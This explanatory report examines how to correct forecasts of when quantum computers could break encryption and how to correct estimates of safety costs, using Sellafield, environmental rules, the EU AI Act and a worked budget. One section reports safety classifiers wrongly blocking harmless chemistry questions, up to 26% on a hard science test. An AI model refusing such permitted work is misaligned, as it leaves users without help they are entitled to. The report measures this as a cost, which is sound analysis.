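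In surveys that use the Delphi method, experts see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. A 2025 review found 13 Delphi studies of AI's future from the previous decade. Experts can learn from each other, but they can also move toward the group's view without new evidence, which makes the final range look more certain than it should. Organizers should publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones.

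## How should forecasts of code-breaking quantum computers be corrected?

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is a machine that can break widely used public-key encryption in practical time. Banks, browsers and governments use this encryption to set up secure connections. Breaking it requires calculations that ordinary computers can't finish in any useful time. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could find those factors quickly.

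The usual test is whether a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 within 24 hours by factoring a number 2,048 binary digits long. This milestone is much clearer than human-level AI, so forecasters have less to disagree about. The date is still hard to forecast because the machine engineers can build and the machine the task requires both keep changing.

### The machine available and the machine needed

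Qubits, the quantum version of bits, lose their information easily. Engineers can compensate by encoding one reliable "logical" qubit in many unreliable physical ones. The number of physical qubits needed to break a code therefore depends on the factoring method, the error correction and the quality of the hardware.

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney lowered the figure to under a million, but his new design might take up to a week, which is too slow for the 24-hour test. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, the security consultant Ivezic (2026) describes a newer design, the Pinnacle Architecture, that needs fewer than 100,000 qubits under aggressive assumptions.

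Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much internet traffic and most cryptocurrency, looks easier to break than RSA-2048. Google and its research partners estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 qubits could be enough to break it, according to the World Economic Forum's *The global race to quantum-safe cybersecurity has just changed gears* (2026). A well-calibrated forecast for RSA-2048 may therefore give too late a date for anyone who relies on elliptic curves, as Shaw also argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*.

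The table shows how much these estimates matter for a hypothetical machine that has 1,000 good qubits today and doubles its number of qubits every two years.

| Qubits needed today | Wait if the need stays fixed | Wait if the need also halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 29 years | 14 years |
| 1 million | 20 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 13 years | 7 years |

Cutting the requirement from 20 million qubits to 100,000 shortens the wait by about 15 years without any improvement in the machine. A forecaster who extrapolates only the hardware ignores possible changes in the requirement. If hardware progress and the requirement are equally uncertain and independent, her range will be about 30% too narrow.

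Her date will probably be too late as well, because the lowest published requirement can only fall. The true requirement could still turn out higher than that if real hardware doesn't meet a design's assumptions.

### What the yearly survey asks

The best-known forecasts come from a survey that Michele Mosca and Marco Piani run for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk. They published the first report in November 2019 and the seventh in March 2026. The newest, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives a 28 to 49% chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) within 10 years and a 51 to 70% chance within 15.

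For these figures, experts choose one of seven probability categories for each period. Mosca and Piani then average the answers twice, once using the lowest probability in each category and once using the highest. The two averages are not the ends of a range of uncertainty, though they are easy to mistake for one. The last column of the table shows the 26 experts' answers for the ten-year period, based on Ivezic's account.

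| Category | Low reading | High reading | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (under 1%) | 0% | 1% | 7 in the lowest two categories |
| Very unlikely (under 5%) | 1% | 5% | |
| Unlikely (under 30%) | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely (about 50%) | 30% | 70% | 7 |
| Likely (over 70%) | 70% | 95% | 4 |
| Very likely (over 95%) | 95% | 99% | 1 |
| Extremely likely (over 99%) | 99% | 100% | 1 |

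The gap between 28% and 49% comes only from the coarseness of the answer categories. About half of it comes from the seven experts who chose the middle category, which covers 30 to 70%. If everyone had given an exact number, the gap would vanish, but the experts would be just as unsure about the date.

The names of the two readings add to the confusion. Mosca and Piani call the high one "optimistic", which makes sense to a physicist who wants the machine but not to a bank that fears it. A German government study caused a similar misunderstanding. In *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (Bashiri, 2025), an official reports the study's "conservative estimate" that CRQCs are likely within 16 years. One reader took this as a cautious date for security planning, but the researchers meant that CRQCs would very probably arrive by then.

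The panel is small and changes from year to year. It had 40 members in 2022 and 26 in the latest survey, none of them based in China. Many respondents work on building quantum computers, so they know the field unusually well but may be too optimistic about it. Mosca and Piani also work for evolutionQ, which sells products that protect against quantum attacks. They disclose this in their reports, and in several years they have published the raw counts, so readers can check the averages. Their conflict of interest is a better reason to distrust phrases such as "intolerable risk" than the numbers.

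### How the answers have changed

The figures for the first three surveys in the table come from the raw counts in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022), Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023), and their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024). The last column gives the median date implied by the midpoints for 10 and 15 years, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and counting from the end of the survey year.

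| Survey | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 31–55% | 2039 |
| 2023 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 33–54% | 2040 |
| 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% | 2039 |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% | 2038 |

The estimated chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years has risen in every survey since 2022, but the implied arrival date has hardly moved. Each survey's ten-year window ends a year later than the last, so the estimate should rise even if nobody changes their mind. Between 2024 and 2025, the midpoint estimate rose by 12 percentage points, about five of which came from the later window.

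Chance could explain part of the rest. If the two panels were independent random samples, the standard error of the change would be about nine points. The panels overlap, so the true standard error is probably smaller. Even so, the "record" ten-year estimate is weak evidence of a change in expert opinion.

Press accounts can exaggerate the change further. Ivezic writes that the low reading rose from 14% to 28%, but the low reading in the 2024 report was 19%, and 14% was the high reading for its five-year forecast. He also notes that the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances of a CRQC by the mid-2030s, before estimates fell in 2022 and 2023.

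One respondent told Mosca and Piani in 2023 that he had deliberately given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, which pushes his predicted date back by a year each time. His forecasts are consistent with each other only if his range of dates is very wide. The same is true of AI researchers who always predict success in twenty years.

### Widening the survey's forecast

The midpoints of the latest survey are 38.5% for 10 years and 60.5% for 15. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that passes through both has a median wait of about 12 years and a standard deviation of 0.73. Counting from the start of 2026, its 80% range runs from late 2030 to 2057. The chance of arrival within *t* years is:

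Φ((ln *t* − ln 12.4) / (0.73 × widening factor))

| Widening factor | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 39% | 61% | 75% | 89% |
| 1.3 | 17% | 41% | 58% | 69% | 83% |
| 1.9 | 26% | 44% | 56% | 64% | 74% |

The factor of 1.9 from the earlier examples more than doubles the chance of a CRQC within five years. But the starting figure of 11% is an extrapolation, because the curve uses only the experts' answers for 10 and 15 years. To show how well this extrapolation works, the next table compares the five-year chance from the same kind of curve with the chance the experts gave in each earlier survey.

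| Survey | Five-year chance from the curve | Experts' five-year answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2% | 1–6% |
| 2023 | 5% | 4–11% |
| 2024 | 4% | 5–14% |

The bell curve gave a lower chance than the experts did in 2024, and one near the bottom of their range in the other two years. The experts' average forecast has a fatter early tail than a bell curve because a few enthusiasts expect an early arrival. The experts' own five-year figure in the latest survey may therefore be above 11%. If so, part of the widening would correct for the curve's poor fit rather than for the experts' overprecision.

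The 2024 counts can also be used to test the experts themselves. If an expert gives a CRQC less than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, her 90% range starts more than ten years away, so it will miss any arrival within ten years. If she gives it more than a 95% chance, her range ends within ten years, so it will miss any later arrival. The table shows how many ranges are certain to miss for each possible arrival time.

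| Arrival after the 2024 survey | 90% ranges certain to miss, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 23 |
| 5 to 10 years | 15 |
| 10 to 15 years | 6 |
| 15 to 20 years | 6 |
| 20 to 30 years | 12 |
| After 30 years, or never | 16 |

Whatever happens, at least six of the 32 ranges (19%) will miss, when only 10% should. The experts are therefore overprecise as a group and would need to widen their ranges by a factor of at least 1.25. One respondent put the chance of breaking RSA within five years at "exactly zero", then added that progress might accelerate very suddenly.

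The survey's average needs less widening than the individual forecasts because it already includes the disagreement between experts and because Mosca and Piani ask about fixed dates instead of ranges.

A factor of 1.9 also gives an implausibly high 9% chance of a CRQC by the end of 2027. The machines of 2026 are far too small, and new designs still require tens of thousands of qubits or more. A factor of 1.3 lowers that chance to about 3% and is a better choice for this survey.

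### Should the date move as well?

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel extrapolated trends in the qubit numbers and error rates of existing machines instead of relying on opinions. They gave less than a 5% chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039, even though they considered their assumptions generally optimistic. The curve fitted to the latest expert survey gives about a 53% chance by then.

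Sevilla and Riedel's forecast for 2039 can't be scored yet, but they also gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate basic fault-tolerant computation with superconducting qubits before 2026. Google came close in 2024, when its Willow chip kept information in a logical qubit more than twice as long as its best physical qubit could. This demonstrated memory rather than computation, so the forecast didn't clearly fail, but progress was near the fast end of what Sevilla and Riedel thought plausible.

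The larger problem is that they extrapolated improvements in the available machines but not reductions in the size of machine needed. Gidney's 2025 estimate cut that size to a twentieth. If hardware doubles every two years, as in the invented example, this moves their 5% date almost nine years earlier, from 2039 to about 2030. The expert curve gives 11% by the end of 2030, so most of the apparent conflict between the two forecasts disappears.

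The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein includes progress in algorithms and error correction in his trend, and he gets a much earlier date. In the discussion of the German study, he puts his median for a public demonstration at 2032. He placed public bets on that date at even odds in 2014, 2017 and 2023. His forecast has stayed stable, but that doesn't show it is accurate, and nobody can settle the bets yet.

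Bernstein also expects a secret attack about three years before a public demonstration. Ivezic reports that most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research in the latest survey thought such research could shift the timeline by at least two years. In principle, the survey's main question covers secret machines too, but experts can judge only the progress they can see. Anyone worried about secret attacks therefore has reason to use an earlier date than someone betting on a public demonstration.

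The Pinnacle design and Google's elliptic-curve estimate appeared after the expert survey closed. If hardware doubles every two years, a tenfold fall in the requirement would bring a code-breaking machine more than six years closer. But the experts presumably expected some progress of this kind, and the aggressive assumptions may not hold.

Other considerations point to a later date. One respondent to the 2022 survey looked at how long technologies such as Wi-Fi, flash memory and several generations of transistors had taken to develop, and concluded that 20 to 30 years was plausible. This is informal reference class forecasting. Another said in 2024 that very few successful engineering projects had been this difficult, so there may be no good reference class.

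The physicist Klaus Mølmer raised the possibility that governments will have less reason to pay for a code-breaking machine once the world has replaced its vulnerable encryption. If so, forecasts of an early arrival could help delay the machine by prompting that replacement.

The case for shifting the forecast is therefore weaker than the case for widening it somewhat, and it depends on the forecast's purpose. Someone betting on a public demonstration can reasonably leave the median where it is. A security planner could shorten every wait by about a fifth, which would move the median two and a half years earlier, to late 2035. The size of that shift is a judgment based on the experts' views about secret research and the newer designs.

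| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey curve | 11% | 39% | 61% | 89% |
| Widened by 1.3 | 17% | 41% | 58% | 83% |
| Waits a fifth shorter, widened by 1.3 | 23% | 50% | 67% | 88% |

### Mosca's inequality

An attacker doesn't need a quantum computer today to profit from one later. Spies can copy encrypted messages now, store them, and read them once a CRQC exists. A message is therefore safe only if it stops being sensitive before the machine arrives. Mosca expressed this as an inequality. An organization has a problem if:

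secrecy time + migration time > arrival time

Secrecy time is how long the data must stay secret, and migration time is how long the organization will take to replace its encryption. The last message it sends under the old encryption, at the end of the migration, must stay secret for the full secrecy time.

Suppose a bank's trading plans are sensitive for one year and replacing its encryption will take four. The bank is then exposed if a CRQC arrives within five years. The survey curve gives an 11% chance of this, even though the median arrival time is 12 years, and widening the curve by a factor of 1.3 raises the chance to 17%.

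If a leak would cost $100 million, the expected loss rises from $11 million to $17 million. Paying an extra $15 million to finish before there is any real danger now makes sense, although the median hasn't changed. The extra cost should include the risk of mistakes, since a rushed migration can create weaknesses that ordinary hackers can exploit. The bank's decision depends on the probability of an early arrival, and the median alone gives almost no information about that. A forecast with a median of 20 years and twice the survey's spread would also give the bank a 17% risk.

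Under the survey curve, the bank can keep the risk below 5% if its secrecy and migration periods total no more than 3.7 years. Widening the curve by 1.3 reduces that limit to 2.6 years.

For secrets that must last for decades, widening the forecast instead lowers the estimated risk. If a government needs five years to migrate and its files must stay secret for another 25, the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer arrives in time to expose them falls from 89% to 83%. Either figure is high enough that the government should protect those files first.

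Migration time is also a forecast, and large IT projects often run late. If there is a one-in-five chance that the bank's migration takes eight years instead of four, the bank's risk rises from 17% to 21%. Correcting both sides of the inequality therefore means widening the forecast of migration time as well as the forecast of when the machine will arrive.

### The official deadlines

Governments have mostly set deadlines near the early end of the experts' range. An American executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 and to update authentication, the systems that prove who sent a message, by 2031. The European Union wants its members to begin the transition by the end of 2026 and to protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2030. France expects all government and critical-infrastructure purchases to be quantum-safe by 2030, and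 Canada plans to finish converting its high-priority systems by the end of 2031.

The table gives the chance that a CRQC arrives before these deadlines, taking each as the end of the year.

| Deadline | Survey curve | Widened by 1.3 | Waits a fifth shorter, widened by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| End of 2031 | 16% | 22% | 30% |

It makes sense to give authentication the later date, because an attacker has to forge a signature while people still accept it. Copying old messages doesn't help, so the secrecy time is effectively zero. For encryption, these percentages understate the danger. Suppose an agency sends a file just before the end of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years. If someone has copied the file and a CRQC arrives by the end of 2040, it will be exposed. The chance of arrival by then is about 60% on the survey curve and 58% after widening, so agencies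 with such files can't treat 2030 as a safe date under either forecast.

The deadlines may also be hard to meet. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) reported that standards for the new encryption should be ready within five years but that the global transition would probably take decades. The American standards agency published its first standards in 2024, eight years after it began the selection process. Muncaster's *Europol and US GAO Sound the Alarm Over Quantum Threats* (2026) reported that the European police agency and the US Government Accountability Office both called for a faster transition in October 2026. If RAND's estimate of the transition time is even roughly right, many systems will still use vulnerable encryption in 2038, the survey's median date.

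## Do estimates of safety costs need the same correction?

Safety costs include replacing vulnerable encryption, government spending to build or clean up hazardous facilities, and company spending to comply with safety rules such as emissions limits. They also include making a product slower or less useful, as when a chatbot refuses some harmless questions in order to block dangerous ones. Clean-up has mostly cost more than estimated, while complying with rules has more often cost less. Adding the same percentage to every estimate would therefore correct some and make others worse.

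### The rising cost of Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, is Britain's largest and most hazardous nuclear site. Work began there in the 1940s, and its operators gave little thought to dismantling the buildings or removing the waste later. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body, has owned the site since 2005 and publishes an estimate of the remaining clean-up cost.

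| Date | Estimated remaining cost |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | £46.6 billion |
| March 2012 | £67.5 billion |
| 2018 | £91 billion |
| March 2024 | £136 billion |
| March 2025 | £151.2 billion |
| March 2026 | £190.7 billion |

The first two figures come from *Managing risk reduction at Sellafield* (2012) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The next two come from its reports *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2018) and *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024), and the last two from the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*.

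Inflation explains part of the rise, but far from all of it. After adjusting for inflation, the estimate rose by 45% between 2009 and 2012 and by 19% between 2019 and 2024. It rose by another 26% in the year to March 2026, when inflation added only about 2%. The estimate covers only the work still to do, so it should fall as the work proceeds.

The NDA describes its current site plans as 50% estimates, meaning that the final cost is as likely to be below the estimate as above it. If that were true, the estimate should fall about as often as it rises. By 2012, however, every revision of the operators' long-term plans had raised the cost, and the NDA expected further rises before costs levelled off, so its estimate should already have been higher. The estimate did hold steady for a few years before 2018, but overall it has been biased low.

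Some of the latest increase comes from funding decisions rather than engineering mistakes. Limited funding has delayed some work, and each extra year adds the cost of guards, maintenance and managers. The expected end date moved from 2120 to 2145. The NDA also added £7.7 billion for the site's electrical system and raised its estimates for future projects to match the recent cost of similar work.

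Readers of the NDA's headline accounts could miss most of this. The accounts also give a discounted figure, which counts a pound spent decades from now as less than a pound today. Sellafield's discounted cost rose by only 5% in the year to March 2026, partly because the Treasury changed the discount rates. At the NDA's other old reactor sites, postponing work added £5.9 billion to the undiscounted cost but reduced the discounted cost by £0.5 billion.

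The estimates for individual projects were also too precise. In 2012 the National Audit Office found that Sellafield's major projects included contingencies of 0.9% to 13.5%, although costs on the projects then under construction had already risen by 10% to 117%. In 2019 Sellafield estimated that a replacement laboratory would cost between £486 million and £1 billion, after allowing for optimism. The latest estimate is £1.5 billion to £1.8 billion, so the lowest figure is now 50% above the highest figure from 2019. Sellafield had also estimated an 80% chance that the laboratory could support a new plutonium plant by October 2027. The date is now November 2033 at the earliest, and Sellafield paused the project in 2024 after spending about £265 million.

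The range for the whole site is much wider. In 2024 the NDA thought the clean-up could cost from £116 billion to £253 billion, a range that extends much further above the central estimate than below it. Two years later, the central estimate had moved nearly halfway to the top of that range. The NDA doesn't attach a probability to its ranges, so nobody can calculate a hit rate for them.

Sellafield is a single, unusually difficult site, and its record may be improving. In 2024 the National Audit Office found that most of its newer major projects were on course to match their original plans, though still years from completion. But the errors are in the same direction as the cost overruns on nuclear construction, and Sellafield's managers face a difficulty that builders don't, because they lack detailed records of how some of the old waste stores were designed and what is in them.

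### Why rules often cost less than expected

Forecasts of what safety rules will cost have a different record. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999; journal version 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Eighteen were US federal rules, four were from California and three were from other countries. Each had a cost estimate from the regulator and a fairly detailed later study, usually by independent researchers. An estimate counted as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it, or within the regulator's own margin of error.

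| What the regulator estimated | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract reports six underestimates of total cost, but that number matches the results for unit costs. The results for total cost show only two underestimates, both for fairly small rules.

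Regulators overestimated total costs partly because they overestimated how much the rules would achieve. A standard for coke ovens cost industry far less than predicted, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply. The regulator also greatly overestimated how many workers a cotton dust rule would affect. When costs are low because companies don't fully comply, society also gets less protection, and a company that intends to comply fully can't count on the same saving.

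The cost per unit is a better guide for such a company, and estimates of it are less biased. Among the 18 federal rules, regulators overestimated the unit cost of six, underestimated six and were accurate on six. Six of the seven Californian and foreign estimates were too high, which is why overestimates outnumber underestimates in the full sample. The federal errors resemble those of Ruth, the invented forecaster whose ranges were centered correctly but too narrow. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 80% range would need to run from about half the estimate to a little over double.

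New technology explains many of the overestimates. When American regulators first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, they didn't expect a chemical called HFC-134a to replace the CFC used in refrigeration. Within a few years, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Regulators often have to show that companies can meet a rule with existing methods, so their estimates leave out inventions that the rule may encourage.

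Regulators overestimated costs most consistently for rules that let companies choose how to comply. Eight of the 25 rules used a market incentive, such as tradable permits to pollute, and regulators overestimated the costs of seven. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) draws a similar lesson from the US Environmental Protection Agency's reappraisal of its rule on mercury pollution. Flexible rules are generally cheaper and cope better with surprises. They may also be overrepresented among the 25, because economists find them interesting and permit prices make their costs easy to study.

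Harrington and colleagues point out that if new technology makes complying with rules cheaper than expected, it should do the same for public construction projects, yet those usually cost more than expected. One likely explanation is that a rule leads hundreds of companies to look for a cheaper method, and the best one spreads. Sellafield has one owner and a set of unique buildings, so a cheaper method for emptying one silo may be of little use elsewhere.

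Innovation also takes time. Regulators spent two years developing the CFC rule, and companies used those years to look for alternatives. If the rule had taken effect immediately, its cost might have been close to the first estimate. AI companies subject to a new law with a short deadline may therefore save less than the historical record suggests.

Other errors make estimates too low. Regulators often leave out categories of cost, such as managers' attention, interrupted production and delayed inventions. Other researchers examined five hazardous waste rules and found that in three of them, the regulator had omitted an important type of waste because it wasn't sure the rule would apply to it. A regulator can therefore overestimate a rule's direct costs and still underestimate its full burden on the economy.

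Later reviews of American rules suggest that estimates of benefits are unreliable too. The Cato Institute's *Presume Much* describes 34 reviews by the research group Resources for the Future, which reported benefits for 22 rules or requirements. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, underestimated those of six and been fairly accurate about the other six. This fits the earlier finding that many rules achieved less than predicted. It is also a reason to check whether a cheap rule worked before treating its low cost as good news.

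### The €31 billion estimate for the AI Act

The best-known cost estimate for an AI law concerns the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The Brussels research institute CEPS and two consulting firms, ICF and Wavestone, studied its likely costs for the Commission. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, then used their figures in its own report. According to the think tank's press release by Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the law would also reduce investment in AI by almost 20% and cost a small or medium-sized company using a "high-risk" system up to €400,000.

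Newspapers repeated the total, and CEPS (2021) published a response to the think tank's use of its study. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticized the Commission's analysis and commented on the think tank's. They considered the cost to individual organizations, not the economy-wide total.

A total like €31 billion depends on several uncertain numbers. An analyst has to estimate the cost of making one system comply, multiply it by the number of systems the law will cover, and subtract whatever the companies would have spent anyway. If careful developers already do half of the required testing and documentation, the law adds only half of the cost. Regulators made this kind of mistake in the American rules, misjudging how many workers or how much pollution a rule would affect.

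A single company's cost is also hard to interpret without knowing the company's size. A bill of €400,000 could wipe out a small firm's profit but add only 0.4% to the cost of a €100 million AI model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the costs for general-purpose models as a percentage of the total investment in them.

People can also keep citing large round totals after the proposals they describe have changed. In March 2026, the head of an industry association argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that the Act should be simplified (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). If her €31bn figure is the one from 2021, it refers to a draft that lawmakers later changed.

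Compliance takes time as well as money. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs six to 12 months to implement one technical standard, and European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the Act. Most of these standards would be ready only in late 2025 or early 2026, while most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. That schedule leaves companies little time to find cheaper methods, and they may have to pay consultants to meet the deadline.

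### What a safeguard costs in performance

A developer can measure some safety costs directly. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous material, such as help with making chemical weapons. They use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

Safety classifiers wrongly flag some kinds of questions much more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. If half of a laboratory's questions resembled each set, the classifiers would wrongly block about 14% of them. Someone who uses the chatbot to plan meals would hardly notice the classifiers. An average over all users would therefore be a poor estimate of how often chemists would be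 wrongly blocked.

Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. A developer can therefore reach that level by using more computing power or by blocking more questions, so measuring only one of these can be misleading. A company could report that its small classifier uses very little computing power, even though the classifier annoys many of its scientific users.

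The researchers expect the error rates to fall as models improve, in which case today's measurements would overestimate future rates. But developers may also add new safeguards as their models become more dangerous, each with its own costs. These measurements also can't show whether developers tend to overestimate or underestimate performance costs. That would require comparing developers' predictions from before they built the safeguards with the costs they later measured.

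### Who gains from a high or a low figure?

Incentives help explain why estimates of clean-up costs and estimates of the costs of rules err in different directions. A government agency and its contractor both want a project to go ahead, and neither wants the public to dwell on rising costs. At Sellafield in 2012, the contract required the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to repay all the operator's allowable costs. The estimated cost of the major projects rose by £0.9 billion in less than a year. The operator earned £19 million less than the maximum fees for that year, about 2% of the increase, largely because of rising project costs.

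Regulators and the companies they regulate usually want opposite things, so companies have good reason to complain when a cost estimate is too low. Harrington and colleagues describe a study of American water pollution rules from the 1970s in which industry made most of the comments, and nearly all those about specific costs. Between drafts, the regulator weakened the rules and raised its cost estimates. Several environmental laws also encourage regulators to estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the average.

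The 25 rules don't support some critics' suspicion that regulators understate costs to get their rules approved, at least for the two American federal agencies in the sample. Industry has a clearer motive to exaggerate them. Before the United States limited sulfur dioxide from power plants, industry estimated costs as high as $1,500 per ton, but permits later traded at about $150.

Most published figures about AI also come from people with an interest in the result. The Commission wanted its proposal to look affordable, and Haataja and Bryson call the Center for Data Innovation a "high-profile US lobbyist". An AI developer can benefit from a low figure for its own safeguard, which helps to sell the product, or from a high one, which would help it to argue against a law that made such safeguards compulsory. A motive is a good reason to check a figure, but it doesn't show how large the error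 is.

### A worked safety budget

Suppose an AI company expects safety to cost $100 million over several years. Of that, $50 million is for a secure facility for its most capable models, and $20 million is the regulator's estimate of what complying with a new rule will cost. The other $30 million covers screening conversations and the loss of customers from blocking harmless questions.

The facility is a one-off construction project, so the company uses the uplifts given earlier for large dams, 26% at the 50th percentile and 99% at the 80th. For the rule, the company can use the unit costs of all 25 rules, of which 12 were below the range counted as accurate, seven were within it and six were above it. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to those proportions gives a median of 78% of the estimate. The screening costs have no suitable reference class, so the company leaves that estimate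 unchanged and assumes an 80% range from half the estimate to double it.

| Part of the budget | Estimate | Reference class | Corrected median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure facility | $50 million | Large dams | $63 million | $31–126 million |
| Complying with the rule | $20 million | 25 safety rules | $16 million | $7–37 million |
| Screening and lost customers | $30 million | None | $30 million | $15–60 million |
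| Total | $100 million | | $117 million | $75–191 million |

The median total is higher than the sum of the three medians because costs can rise by more than they can fall. The range for the total assumes that the three parts vary independently. If they all rose or fell together, perhaps because engineers' wages changed, the range would be wider, from $53 million to $223 million.

If the company applied the dam figures to the whole budget, it would set aside $199 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget, while about $160 million is enough under the separate corrections. It would also reserve $40 million for the rule, which is more than the top of the 80% range for that part.

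The estimates still depend heavily on the choice of reference class. If the company treated its facility as a railway, the median cost would rise from $63 million to $70 million, but the budget needed for an 80% chance of covering the cost would fall from about $100 million to $79 million. If the new rule resembles the American federal rules more than the full sample, the median cost of compliance should stay at $20 million. If most of the facility's cost is software, even $126 million is too low as a cautious figure, because IT project costs have a fat tail.

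None of these corrections is based on data comparing the expected and actual costs of AI safety work. The data on dams and pollution rules are substitutes, and the range for screening is a judgment. The much-quoted estimates for the AI Act are also forecasts, about a law whose main high-risk requirements were not due to start until August 2026. The company should replace the substitutes with its own results as soon as it has them, starting with screening costs, which it can measure within months.
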